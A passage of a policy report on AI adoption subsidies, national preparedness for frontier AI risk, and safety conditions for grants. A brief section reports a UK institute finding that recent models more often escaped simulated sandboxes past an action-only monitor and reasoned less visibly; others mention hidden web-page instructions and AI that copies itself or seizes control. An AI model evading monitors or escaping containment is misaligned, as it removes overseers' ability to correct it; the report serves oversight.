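Most of the measures that followed were voluntary or narrow. In June China published its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives each one a digital identity (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). In July internet companies, including Baidu, signed a pact on personal data (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). A binding rule took effect on 15 July, but it covers AI that offers continuing emotional companionship and exempts work assistants (Hong Kong China News Agency, *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*, 2026).

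In November, twenty organisations, led by a state research institute and including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, released a convention on agents. Its eight commitments include stronger security and faster deployment in traditional industries, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

The courts may matter more than any of these. Yablonskaya (2026) writes in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court has said providers of generative AI software are liable only if they were at fault, and that the official commentary calls for more care from developers and providers when systems are more autonomous. That gives companies selling packaged agents a reason to fix weak default settings. It helps less when a firm downloads free code and sets it up badly itself.

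So by early December China does not appear to have had a binding rule written for agents that do office work. Its general privacy and cybersecurity laws applied throughout, and nobody repealed or suspended a rule on agents to make room for the subsidies. Local governments promoted adoption before the specific safeguards existed, which is the only one of the three meanings of "undercut" that fits.

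### How much the money added

The OpenClaw craze was well under way before Longgang published its draft. Nearly 290,000 users of GitHub, which hosts the code, had bookmarked OpenClaw by 9 March. On 6 March, the day before the draft came out, Tencent held a free installation session in Shenzhen that attracted children and pensioners. A research centre under the city's health commission had trained thousands of people that week. The incidents and the 135,000 exposed installations described above all predate the subsidies, so the subsidies cannot have caused them.

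They probably added little afterwards, either. The drafts were open for comment through the height of the craze, and OpenClaw is free, so most people had no use for a software discount. Longgang's earlier measures to support the AI industry, *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施*, already offered companies 30% of their computing costs, up to 6 million yuan. Some firms that later applied under an OpenClaw label would have received money anyway.

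By September the craze had faded. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the program was difficult to set up, that tokens were expensive, and that the United States now had more installations than China. In March, China had reportedly had more. If subsidies had been driving the boom, they should have slowed its decline, but this is a weak test because the draft subsidy measures were never finalised.

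The effect may have been larger for beginners. Free installation removes the only obstacle for people who couldn't configure the program, and they are the least likely to notice that it is open to the internet. A government's backing may also have reassured them. But some of them would otherwise have paid a stranger to install it, which is one of the five risks in the university's notice. An engineer from Moonshot is a safer choice than an anonymous installer, so free installation could have led to more risky installations while making each one less risky.

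No published figures settle this. Comparing Longgang with districts that offered no subsidies would introduce selection bias, because Longgang already had far more AI firms than most districts.

### Local trials with central correction

Supporters of China's approach, which Geopolitechs sums up as "deploy first, govern along the way", can read the same events as a safeguard that worked. Districts tried things out, and the national authorities watched and stepped in where the damage could have been greatest. The emergency team's alert came within three days of Longgang's draft, and the guidelines came within 15. State bodies and banks, which have the most sensitive data, had to hold back, while small firms could experiment. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best order is much the same, with adoption starting where a disaster would do the least damage.

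There is good evidence for part of this reading. Futian, another Shenzhen district, runs its "Government Lobster" inside the government's own network, behind existing cloud security, according to Shenzhen Government Online. That is a controlled trial, with a boundary and someone in charge of it. Beijing also got a safer product without banning OpenClaw. 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers reworked its security and permission systems in a large update on 31 August. They did so for users everywhere, though, and Chinese policy may have had no part in it.

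Longgang's version was much less of a trial, because its draft did not require recipients to report incidents or anyone to inspect their installations. The district could have counted its vouchers without learning whether the installations caused harm. Harm could also spread beyond Longgang, since an attacker who takes over one computer can use it to attack others.

If central correction had worked as a safeguard, later local schemes should have adopted the emergency team's recommendations. But when Longgang gave away tokens in September, more than five months after the March guidelines, firms still only had to scan a code and log in. The warnings may well have made state organisations more careful. They may also be one reason the draft never became final, but lost interest would explain that equally well, since by then many of the people who had queued for a lobster agent had stopped using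 it.

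## How to check whether a strategy prepares for more capable AI

OpenClaw, the agent that Longgang planned to subsidise, sends each request to a separate AI model, which users can replace with a newer one to get better results. A district that pays a firm to install OpenClaw is therefore also helping to fund the use of models that don't exist yet. Much subsidised AI works this way, so a strategy that speeds up adoption ought to consider systems more capable than today's.

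### Three tests

A strategy should name at least one risk that grows as AI becomes more capable, such as a model giving an amateur the knowledge to make a biological weapon, or loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A promise of "trustworthy" AI doesn't pass this test, because it would read the same however capable AI became. Nor does a reference to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, if the government mentions it only as something to build.

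The government should also fund a body that can test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It needs early access to the models, staff who know how to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a budget, all of which an advisory council that meets four times a year lacks.

Finally, the strategy or a law should state which test results require action, what that action is and who decides. The government could delay a model's release, restrict who may use it, or stop paying for products that run on it. Without such a rule, a worrying result may lead only to a report.

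Searching for key terms is not enough to apply these tests. On 29 September 2026, for example, President Trump told US agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. In American documents after that date, the phrase may therefore refer to any AI system, including one as simple as a spam filter.

### What the Athens study counted

The best-known claim on this subject is that governments ignore AGI. In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (May 2025), Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues examined official documents from eleven countries and the EU and reported that none of them addressed AGI.

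The study's main count could not have shown this because AGI was not among the ten keywords it tracked: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, ethic and explainable. The team also states that it had no consistent working definition of AGI, which makes it hard to judge whether a policy deals with it. And the word "risk" appears often in the EU's AI Act mainly because the Act sorts products by how risky they are, so its frequency there is little evidence of attention to future systems.

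Some of the percentages are based on very few mentions. China's score of 0.046% for "risk" is consistent with a single mention in a text of about 2,160 words, in which case one more mention would have doubled it.

The choice of documents is a bigger problem, because many of them are not strategies. For China, the list consists of rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and weather forecasting, and leaves out the 2017 national AI plan. For India, it includes an information technology law from 2000. For Canada, it includes a guide to a bill that had died four months before the study came out. For Japan, it includes a newspaper article and a law firm's blog post. Russia is on the list but has no row in the keyword table.

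For Britain, the list includes the 2025 plan for AI adoption and a House of Lords bill, but not the 2021 national strategy. The list may also be incomplete, because Britain's score of 0.002% for "trustworthiness" requires a text of at least 40,000 words, and those two documents together are far shorter.

Two documents on the list contradict the finding. The Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) names AGI as a research aim and warns that creating it may have negative as well as positive consequences. Amendments in 2024, also on the list, added a definition of "strong artificial intelligence", according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024). India's 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, explains general AI and superintelligence and reports that most experts thought general AI was a long way off.

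The claim is wrong as stated, but the worry behind it is reasonable. Russia's strategy treats AGI mostly as a scientific goal, and the warning takes up half a sentence. India's strategy describes stronger systems without mentioning any risk from them. Neither passage leads to a testing body or a rule about what to do if a test goes badly.

The Athens team also noticed that official documents hardly mention red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This finding bears more directly on preparedness than any keyword count. The team expects lawmakers to keep up because it found 1,639 academic papers on AI law and 1,015 on AGI, with the legal papers growing faster. That is weaker evidence, because more law articles don't give any government the staff or the access to test a model.

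### Britain since 2021

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) covers what the Athens list missed. Ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose aims differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. The strategy therefore promised to coordinate work across government on assessing long-term AI safety, and to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

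The same strategy also promised a programme to increase AI use in sectors that used little of it, so the government considered adoption and extreme risk together. But the strategy passes only the first of the three tests. The work on long-term risk was to include "evaluating technical expertise in government", which suggests that officials did not yet know whether they had anyone able to test a powerful model. The strategy did not set up a testing body or describe what would happen after a bad finding.

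Britain launched its AI Safety Institute two years later, in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The 2021 passage may have made the launch easier, but ChatGPT's release in between had also made the subject urgent for governments. The institute now tests leading models before and after release, and the Treasury gave it another £120 million in October 2026. But its access depends on agreements with the developers, and it has no power to stop a release.

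A testing body that was adequate in 2024 may no longer be, even with more money and access. In December 2026 the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which testers use to see what a model is doing. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are sealed-off test environments, recent models succeeded more often than older ones at getting past a monitor that could see only their actions.

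Britain now describes the risk more plainly than it did in 2021. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. According to the prime minister's office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident reports and independent checks. A cabinet committee under Burnham will deal with AI at home.

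None of this yet covers what the government would do about a model that failed a test. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported. Agreement among the G20 could take years, and Britain can regulate its own market without it. A reason to start with international principles is that a model British regulators keep out of Britain can still do harm from somewhere else.

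### The United States: early access and a company accord

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* blames slow progress on slow adoption and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. It also covers powerful systems at some length. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model risky to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a defence research programme to improve interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its output), control AI systems and make them resist attack. It also recommends test sites, guidance for agencies and government assessments of frontier models for national security risks.

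The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the testing. It has voluntary agreements with the main developers to test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The plan also calls for the Commerce Department to help spread AI through industry, so the department has an interest in both testing AI and promoting its use.

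The plan attaches no consequence to a bad evaluation result. It suggests only that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law. The only penalty in this part of the plan could fall on states that regulate AI. Agencies that hand out AI money are to consider a state's AI rules and limit its funding if those rules might make the money less effective. A state that responded to an alarming test by passing a strict law could therefore lose federal money.

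An executive order of 2 June 2026 went further on testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives officials 60 days to set up a process that works in four steps:

1. Government experts measure a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark.
2. If the model passes a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model".
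3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that defenders of important systems can use the model early.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. It covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. It also doesn't specify what happens if something alarming turns up during the 30 days.

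The White House had narrowed its plan for federal vetting before Trump signed the order. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony over fears that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge (PBS, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). A reported draft had given the government 90 days of access (TechTarget, 2026). The White House denied that it was overseeing models at all, saying oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (King & Spalding, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

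Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, a far more drastic step than the order allows for. The models stayed unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal journal, called the result a licensing system in practice.

This episode shows that the United States can stop a model, but not that it has prepared for such a decision, because nobody outside the government knows which finding would lead to another withdrawal. In September 2026 a group of organisations asked the White House to publish the framework that followed the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework to write rules for frontier AI, and that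 the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release it. Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, since it could help attackers, but that case doesn't extend to the list of possible consequences.

The September accord between Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) deals with the companies' own conduct. Its four layers are controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also stresses that it is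 voluntary. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord has moved faster than many voluntary promises. A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the companies met officials, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That day the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The deadlines for minimum control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to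 ‘monitor model safety’*).

The companies will therefore choose their auditors up to a month before the audit standards are settled. That can be sensible if the auditors help to write the standards, but a company could also pick a firm it expects to be lenient. The company also pays the auditor, much as British insulation installers often paid the coordinators who checked their work. The published terms don't specify what a company has to do after a bad audit. The first auditor's report of a serious problem should make it clearer whether the accord changes anything.

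### The EU and China

The EU has the strongest legal provisions on all three tests, though they are in the AI Act, not in the Apply AI strategy that promotes adoption. The Act sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's introductory text mentions weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and problems of control. The voluntary code that explains how to comply lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

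The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, restrict the model or take it off the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal would automatically end the subsidised use of that model, so the strategy doesn't need a separate clause for that.

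The law has some gaps. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training. The Commission can, however, designate a model below the threshold. The AI Office also has to promote European AI while it polices the largest developers, and the same combination of jobs caused trouble at the US Atomic Energy Commission.

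In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published an AI safety governance framework that listed, as a future risk, AI that gathers resources, copies itself and tries to take control from people. Chinese agencies updated the framework a year later. The Athens study came eight months after the first edition but did not include it among its documents. The framework is voluntary, and China's compulsory assessment of generative AI services deals mostly with what the models write. A network of Chinese institutes has worked on frontier safety since 2025, but no published rule obliges a developer to hold back a model that the network finds dangerous.

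China's summit statements support the same conclusion. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America no written statement from the talks included this. A shared phrase is some progress between rivals, and each side can hold the other to it, but neither has said how it would check that the other is complying.

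### Two countries that import their AI

Norway and South Africa buy most of their advanced AI from foreign companies, so they cannot ask a domestic developer for early access. Koundouri and colleagues found nothing on AGI in either country's documents. The errors over Russia and India make that finding less trustworthy, but the keyword percentages suggest that both governments were mainly concerned with ethics. The percentages correspond to about 45 mentions of "ethic" and 13 of "risk" in Norway's 2020 strategy, which has roughly 24,500 words, and to about 19 and 6 in South Africa's 2024 framework, which has about 3,600.

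Neither document sets up a body to test frontier models. According to the Athens study, Norway encourages ethical reviews but has no formal audits, while South Africa encourages third-party audits and was still designing a way to keep its policy up to date.

Norway and South Africa are nevertheless in quite different positions. Norway belongs to the EU's single market and planned to apply the AI Act, so the AI Office would test large models on its behalf. South Africa has no such arrangement, but its government could still decide which models public offices may buy, and it could ask a foreign testing body for results. Kenya and Singapore joined an international network of testing bodies when it started in November 2024. Singapore had already made a university research centre its AI safety institute, which suggests that a small country that imports AI models can afford some testing of its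 own.

| Government | Risks it names | Who can test | What a bad finding leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cyberattacks and weapons | CAISI and the NSA, by agreement with developers | No published rule, but one forced withdrawal |
| United Kingdom | Loss of control, and AI with aims of its own | AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers | No published rule |
| European Union | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | AI Office, with a legal right to access | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
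| China | Loss of control, in a voluntary framework | A network of institutes | No published rule for frontier risks |
| Norway | Mainly ethical concerns | The EU, once the AI Act applies there | The same as in the EU |
| South Africa | Mainly ethical concerns | Nobody named | Nothing stated |

### How adoption money buys future models

Suppose a firm gets a grant in January for a customer service tool. An official asks how the tool behaves, and the firm sends in a test report. In June the company that runs the underlying model replaces it with a newer one for every customer. The tool has the same name and price, and the grant still covers it, but the test report describes the old model. The new model may also have abilities the old one lacked, such as taking actions on the firm's accounts.

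Software that runs on the supplier's computers normally changes during a subscription. A government that subsidises a subscription for three years therefore subsidises, in effect, every model the supplier releases in that time. When OpenAI offered ChatGPT to American agencies for $1 a year, they were buying access to a service whose models change.

Upgrades often make a product safer. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, and the supplier can fix a security hole for all its customers on the same day. A company can switch off a hosted model in minutes, whereas Australia had to send inspectors to remove dangerous foil insulation roof by roof. Keeping every subsidised firm on the version officials approved would leave many with known faults. The problem is therefore upgrades that add abilities nobody has tested in the firm's setting.

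A model that a firm downloads doesn't change unless the firm replaces it, so its test report stays valid. But if someone discovers in 2027 that the model is dangerous, nobody can recall the copies already in use. The American action plan encourages small firms to adopt such models, partly because they make a firm less dependent on any one supplier.

Dependence on AI raises the cost of withdrawing a model. Suppose a regulator discovers a flaw that the supplier will need a fortnight to fix, and estimates that leaving the model in use until then would cost each firm £2,000 in expected harm. In the first year, most firms still have their old software and staff who know how to use it, so a fortnight without AI costs them £1,000 each, and the regulator withdraws the model. Three years later the old software has gone and a fortnight without AI costs £5,000, so the regulator has good reason to leave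 the model running, even with the same flaw and the same evidence.

In that example, the number of firms using the model makes no difference, because the harm and the cost of withdrawal grow together. The number matters when a single malicious user could do the damage, for instance by using the model to attack a power grid. If the expected harm is £100 million and withdrawal costs £5,000 a firm, withdrawal is worthwhile as long as no more than 20,000 firms use the model. A subsidy that raises the number of firms from 10,000 to 40,000 would make withdrawal cost more than the harm it prevents.

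In both examples, the regulator correctly weighs costs that the subsidy has increased. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption, one reason for caution is the chance that a sector cannot switch back after a disaster. Subsidies that speed adoption without preserving an alternative make that outcome more likely.

Some evidence suggests that this pressure is real. Within weeks of the June order, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warned companies of a "dependency risk", because a 30-day review could delay their access to new abilities. TechTarget expected heads of IT to reconsider their plans and contracts. These lawyers and journalists were anticipating trouble, and neither article shows that any firm lost money. But if a voluntary 30-day delay to a model nobody has used yet can worry businesses, withdrawing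 one they rely on every day would meet much stronger resistance.

The forced withdrawal in June is partial evidence against this, since the government acted despite the disruption and the models were back after 19 days. Firms could also turn to competing suppliers in the meantime. Switching helps less if several suppliers' models share a flaw, and less still in a country that imports all of its AI, because a foreign government may decide when access ends. A firm that can change models by editing a setting also loses far less from a withdrawal than one that has rebuilt its accounts department around a single product.

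Organisations that receive adoption money are often the least able to manage a sudden change. The June order directs the homeland security department to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This may well protect them, since attackers will have strong models too. But it also puts the most powerful systems in organisations with few specialists to notice when something goes wrong, and the order sets no conditions for using those systems.

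### When silence is not neglect

Defenders of a strategy that never mentions frontier risk can reply that the subject is another body's responsibility. A plan to help bakers and accountants use AI doesn't need a chapter on biological weapons. Specialists can study extreme risks better in a separate institute, which also keeps the people who promote AI apart from the people who test it. Congress eventually made a similar separation for nuclear power.

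Good evidence supports the reply. The EU's duties on the largest models are in the AI Act, which is separate from its adoption strategy. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions possible problems in keeping advanced AI under control. Eight of the eleven countries in the Athens study signed it, including China and the United States. Their governments had therefore already acknowledged the subject, even if their laws and strategies did not mention it. Faveri and Bhasin's counts have the same limitation, because they cover only national AI strategies.

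A reader should therefore apply the three tests to everything a government has published on AI, not only its strategy. Norway passes the tests largely through the EU, and Britain's testing body counts whether or not the country's adoption plans mention it. The reply fails for a country that has neither a separate body of its own nor an arrangement with someone else's, and South Africa, judging by its framework, appears to have neither.

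Separate bodies also have to share what they learn. If testers discover in March that a model helps intruders steal passwords, the office that pays firms to use it needs to know that month. Under the June order, the American assessments come from a classified process, and officials share them with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The sharing clause does not mention the agencies that fund adoption or the rural hospitals that may be using the model.

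## How to attach safety conditions to adoption money

A ministry that pays firms to adopt AI can make safety a condition of the grant. Governments have attached conditions to subsidies for decades, mostly to get jobs, exports or cleaner production in return. Their experience helps show which safety conditions would work.

### What earlier subsidies demanded in return

Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, use four questions to classify the conditions that governments attach to help for firms. They count something as a condition only if the subsidy doesn't pay for it directly. If a grant pays for AI software, buying the software is therefore not a condition, but testing it could be.

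| Question | Answers in past programmes | What it means for an AI grant |
|---|---|---|
| Which behaviour should change? | Wider access to the product, work towards a social goal, sharing profits, reinvesting them | Safe use is a social goal, like lower emissions |
| Are the terms fixed or negotiable? | The same standard for everyone, or a deal with each firm | Fixed terms suit thousands of small grants |
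| Who bears the losses and shares the gains? | Mostly the state bears losses; occasionally it takes royalties | Someone has to pay when a system harms people |
| Can anyone measure compliance? | Certificates, site visits, annual reports | Someone has to test or inspect the system |

KfW, Germany's state-owned development bank, attached a condition that worked to its loans for energy-saving buildings. From 2009 to 2021 it lent at 0.75% interest, when the usual long-term rate was 2.68%. The borrower owed the whole loan until an expert certified that the finished building met an energy standard. KfW then wrote off up to 25% of the debt for a new building and 40% for a renovation, with more relief for a higher standard. It lent about €100 billion, and the buildings it financed in a single year saved roughly 700,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide annually. Some owners would have built to the standard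 anyway, and Mazzucato and Rodrik don't try to establish how many. It helped that energy use is easy to define (a "55" building uses 55% of the energy of a reference building), but few AI products have such a clear measure.

Italy's Law 488/92 gave nearly €26 billion to 77,000 investment projects between 1996 and 2007, mostly in the poorer south. Its conditions were strict on paper. Officials ranked applications by five criteria, paid in instalments and checked whether firms had met their targets. But local politicians decided two of the criteria, environmental impact and innovation. Cingano and colleagues (2022), whom Mazzucato and Rodrik cite, found that the subsidies raised investment and employment, but that less political discretion could have cut the cost substantially. An earlier study suggested that firms had only brought forward investments they had already planned. The money therefore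 had some effect, but the conditions directed it poorly. A safety score would have the same weakness if the officials who assigned it also had to meet an adoption target.

### Before the state pays

A grant office can start by deciding which suppliers may take part. One review then covers all of a supplier's customers, and it can prevent harm that a later inspection would only discover. The drawback is that new suppliers have to wait, which shields established ones from competition. Approval fails when it covers the company but the harm comes from a particular job. Britain's insulation installers all had certificates, yet nearly all of their external wall insulation needed repair. Results can be better, as under Britain's Boiler Upgrade Scheme, which subsidises heat pumps and has a different quality regime. According to the National Audit Office, about 2% of the scheme's installations in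 2024–25 did not fully meet the grant conditions, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2% includes failures unrelated to the quality of the work.

The office can also require a risk check of each system before it pays. For an AI agent, a useful check would establish which accounts the agent can reach, what it does when a web page contains hidden instructions, and who can switch it off. The requirement gives the firm a financial reason to test, but it also adds a fixed cost that weighs most on small grants. A £1,000 test uses up a tenth of a £10,000 grant but a hundredth of a £100,000 one. The state can pay for the test, or require it only where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. If a tenth of 500 grants are for such uses, the tests cost £50,000 instead of £500,000. The check is worthless if the firm only has to tick a box, or if the tester relies on the supplier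 for work.

Paying in stages gives the firm a reason to stay careful after the first test. Britain's Regional Selective Assistance, which subsidised investment in poorer areas, made a first payment just large enough to get a project going. Later payments depended on meeting targets such as creating jobs, and officials visited every year, or more often if a project looked risky. ARPA-E, an American agency that funds energy research, can withdraw its money from projects that miss technical milestones.

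Paying grants in stages is hard on a small firm that has to pay its supplier at once, and it takes up officials' time. ARPA-E's grants average about $2.3 million, which is large enough to justify negotiating milestones with each recipient. An office with thousands of £10,000 grants needs standard milestones. Staged payments also do little for safety if the milestones measure something else. Regional Selective Assistance rewarded jobs and capital spending, and the AI equivalent would be to pay the second instalment as soon as the firm switches the system on. It would be better to pay it once the firm has three months of logs that an inspector can read.

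### How many systems to inspect

Inspecting a random sample is the only one of these measures that tells the government how the whole scheme is doing. It also takes surprisingly few inspections. Suppose that 5% of subsidised AI systems have a serious fault. The chance that one randomly chosen system is sound is 0.95, and the chance that 59 of them are all sound is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

which is just under 0.05. So 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty system. The number is practically the same for a scheme of 5,000 grants as for one of 50,000. In a scheme of 500, the chance is slightly better, about 96%.

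Suppose a government plans 5,000 grants of £10,000 and starts with a round of 500. Each firm gets £5,000 and installs its system. The grant office then picks 59 firms at random and withholds every firm's second £5,000, along with the other 4,500 grants, until inspectors have visited all 59. If each check costs £1,000, all 59 cost £59,000, or 1.2% of the first round's grants. Six inspectors who each do two checks a week need five weeks. With another week to arrange visits and two to settle disputes, the hold lasts eight weeks.

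The first 500 firms lose little by waiting. If they borrow the missing £2.5 million at 8% a year, eight weeks' interest comes to about £31,000, or £62 each. The 4,500 firms in later rounds lose more. If a system is worth £50 a week to its owner, the same delay costs them £1.8 million in total.

Whether checking systems between rounds justifies the delay depends on how much harm the faults would cause. At a 5% fault rate, the later rounds would include 225 faulty systems. Even if the checks led officials to prevent every fault, each would have to cause £8,000 of damage on average to justify the delay. That is plausible for software that decides on benefit claims, but much less so for software that drafts advertisements. The office can shorten the delay by processing the next applications while the inspectors work. If processing takes six weeks, the checks add only two more, and the break-even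 damage falls to £2,000 per faulty system.

The office also has to decide in advance what it will do with the result, because finding one fault doesn't show that the fault rate is 5%.

| True fault rate | Chance that 59 checks find at least one fault | Chance that they find at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 2% |
| 2% | 70% | 11% |
| 5% | 95% | 57% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 94% |

If the office cancelled a scheme at the first fault, it would cancel one with a 1% fault rate almost half the time. If it waited for three faults, it would miss a 5% fault rate 43% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to keep the hold in place after one fault until officials understand the cause, and to stop new grants after three.

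If inspectors overlook half of the faults, the office needs 119 checks for the same 95% chance of catching at least one. The overall fault rate can also hide one bad supplier. With ten equally large suppliers, each gets about six checks, which have only a 26% chance of finding a fault at a supplier with a 5% fault rate. The sample is random only if firms cannot refuse inspection, so the grant terms should require them to let inspectors in.

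### Recovering money and stopping a scheme

Governments like clawback, the recovery of a subsidy from a recipient that broke its conditions, because it costs almost nothing when firms comply. Under the 2023 draft rules for Germany's climate protection contracts, heavy-industry companies had to report every year, have their emissions savings verified, and repay the subsidy if they missed their target. Clawback suits steelworks because they still exist and have assets when the state seeks repayment.

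Clawback works much less well with small suppliers. British insulation installers are liable for the full cost of repairing bad work, and a guarantee covers up to £20,000 if the installer has closed. That is normally enough, since external wall repairs usually cost between £5,000 and £18,000 if done before serious damage sets in, but repairing damp and rot cost more than £250,000 in the worst case so far. By the end of August 2025, 27 of the 194 businesses with outstanding repairs were no longer on the register of TrustMark, the company that runs the quality scheme. TrustMark told the National Audit Office that some directors might close their businesses and open new ones to escape their liabilities.

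Holding back part of the money is therefore safer than relying on getting it back. Clawback can also discourage firms from reporting faults, because a firm that reports one may have to repay its grant. An office can avoid this by letting firms that report promptly and fix the problem keep their money.

A stopping rule applies to the whole scheme, so it can halt harm that no single firm has caused. Its main advantage is that it commits officials before they are under pressure to carry on. ScotWind, Scotland's programme for leasing seabed to wind farm developers, has a similar rule for individual projects. Each developer states how much it will spend on its supply chain and gets no final lease if it spends less than 25% of that. But a developer can revise its statement with the leasing body's approval, so it could lower the promise instead of keeping it. An AI scheme would have a similar loophole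 if the ministry could raise the permitted fault rate after seeing the results.

A stopping rule also punishes careful firms for the faults of others, so it is better to stop one supplier or product first if the faults can be traced to it. The rule needs enough inspections to make a stop by chance unlikely. If an office made 300 random checks and stopped at the tenth fault, it would stop a scheme with a 5% fault rate about 93% of the time and one with a 2% rate about 8% of the time. Some programmes provide for audits but leave the consequences of a bad one unclear. According to Mazzucato and Rodrik, this is true of the American CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories, apart from its rules on China.

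### Utah's pilot of AI prescribing

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to patients, who pay from $4.99 a month. The state has given the company 12 months' relief from rules that would otherwise forbid this, rather than a subsidy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says the relief is not an endorsement. Because the relief is valuable to the company and the state can withdraw it, it gives officials much the same leverage as a staged grant.

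*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* differs on some details. It says two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply for the second stage only if the AI has agreed with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never missed a "hard stop", meaning a reason not to prescribe, such as pregnancy. In the final stage, doctors audit at least 10% of prescriptions every month.

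A company that misses a benchmark stays in its current stage until it meets it. It must report a critical failure or severe injury within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to checking everything. The company must also insure itself or buy insurance that covers mistakes by the AI, and its terms of service cannot exclude liability for medical harm. The insurance and liability rules address the weakness of clawback, because patients can be compensated even if the company has little money of its own.

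The human checks take only 50 hours of doctors' time if each patient gets one prescription, each review takes five minutes, and doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions twice and the next 400 once. But the checks provide limited evidence. If the AI misses no hard stop among 100 patients, the true share of patients affected could still be as high as 3%, by the same arithmetic as for the 59 checks. If it misses none among 500, the limit is 0.6%. Agreement with doctors also doesn't show that patients recover, and the pilot is too new to have shown that.

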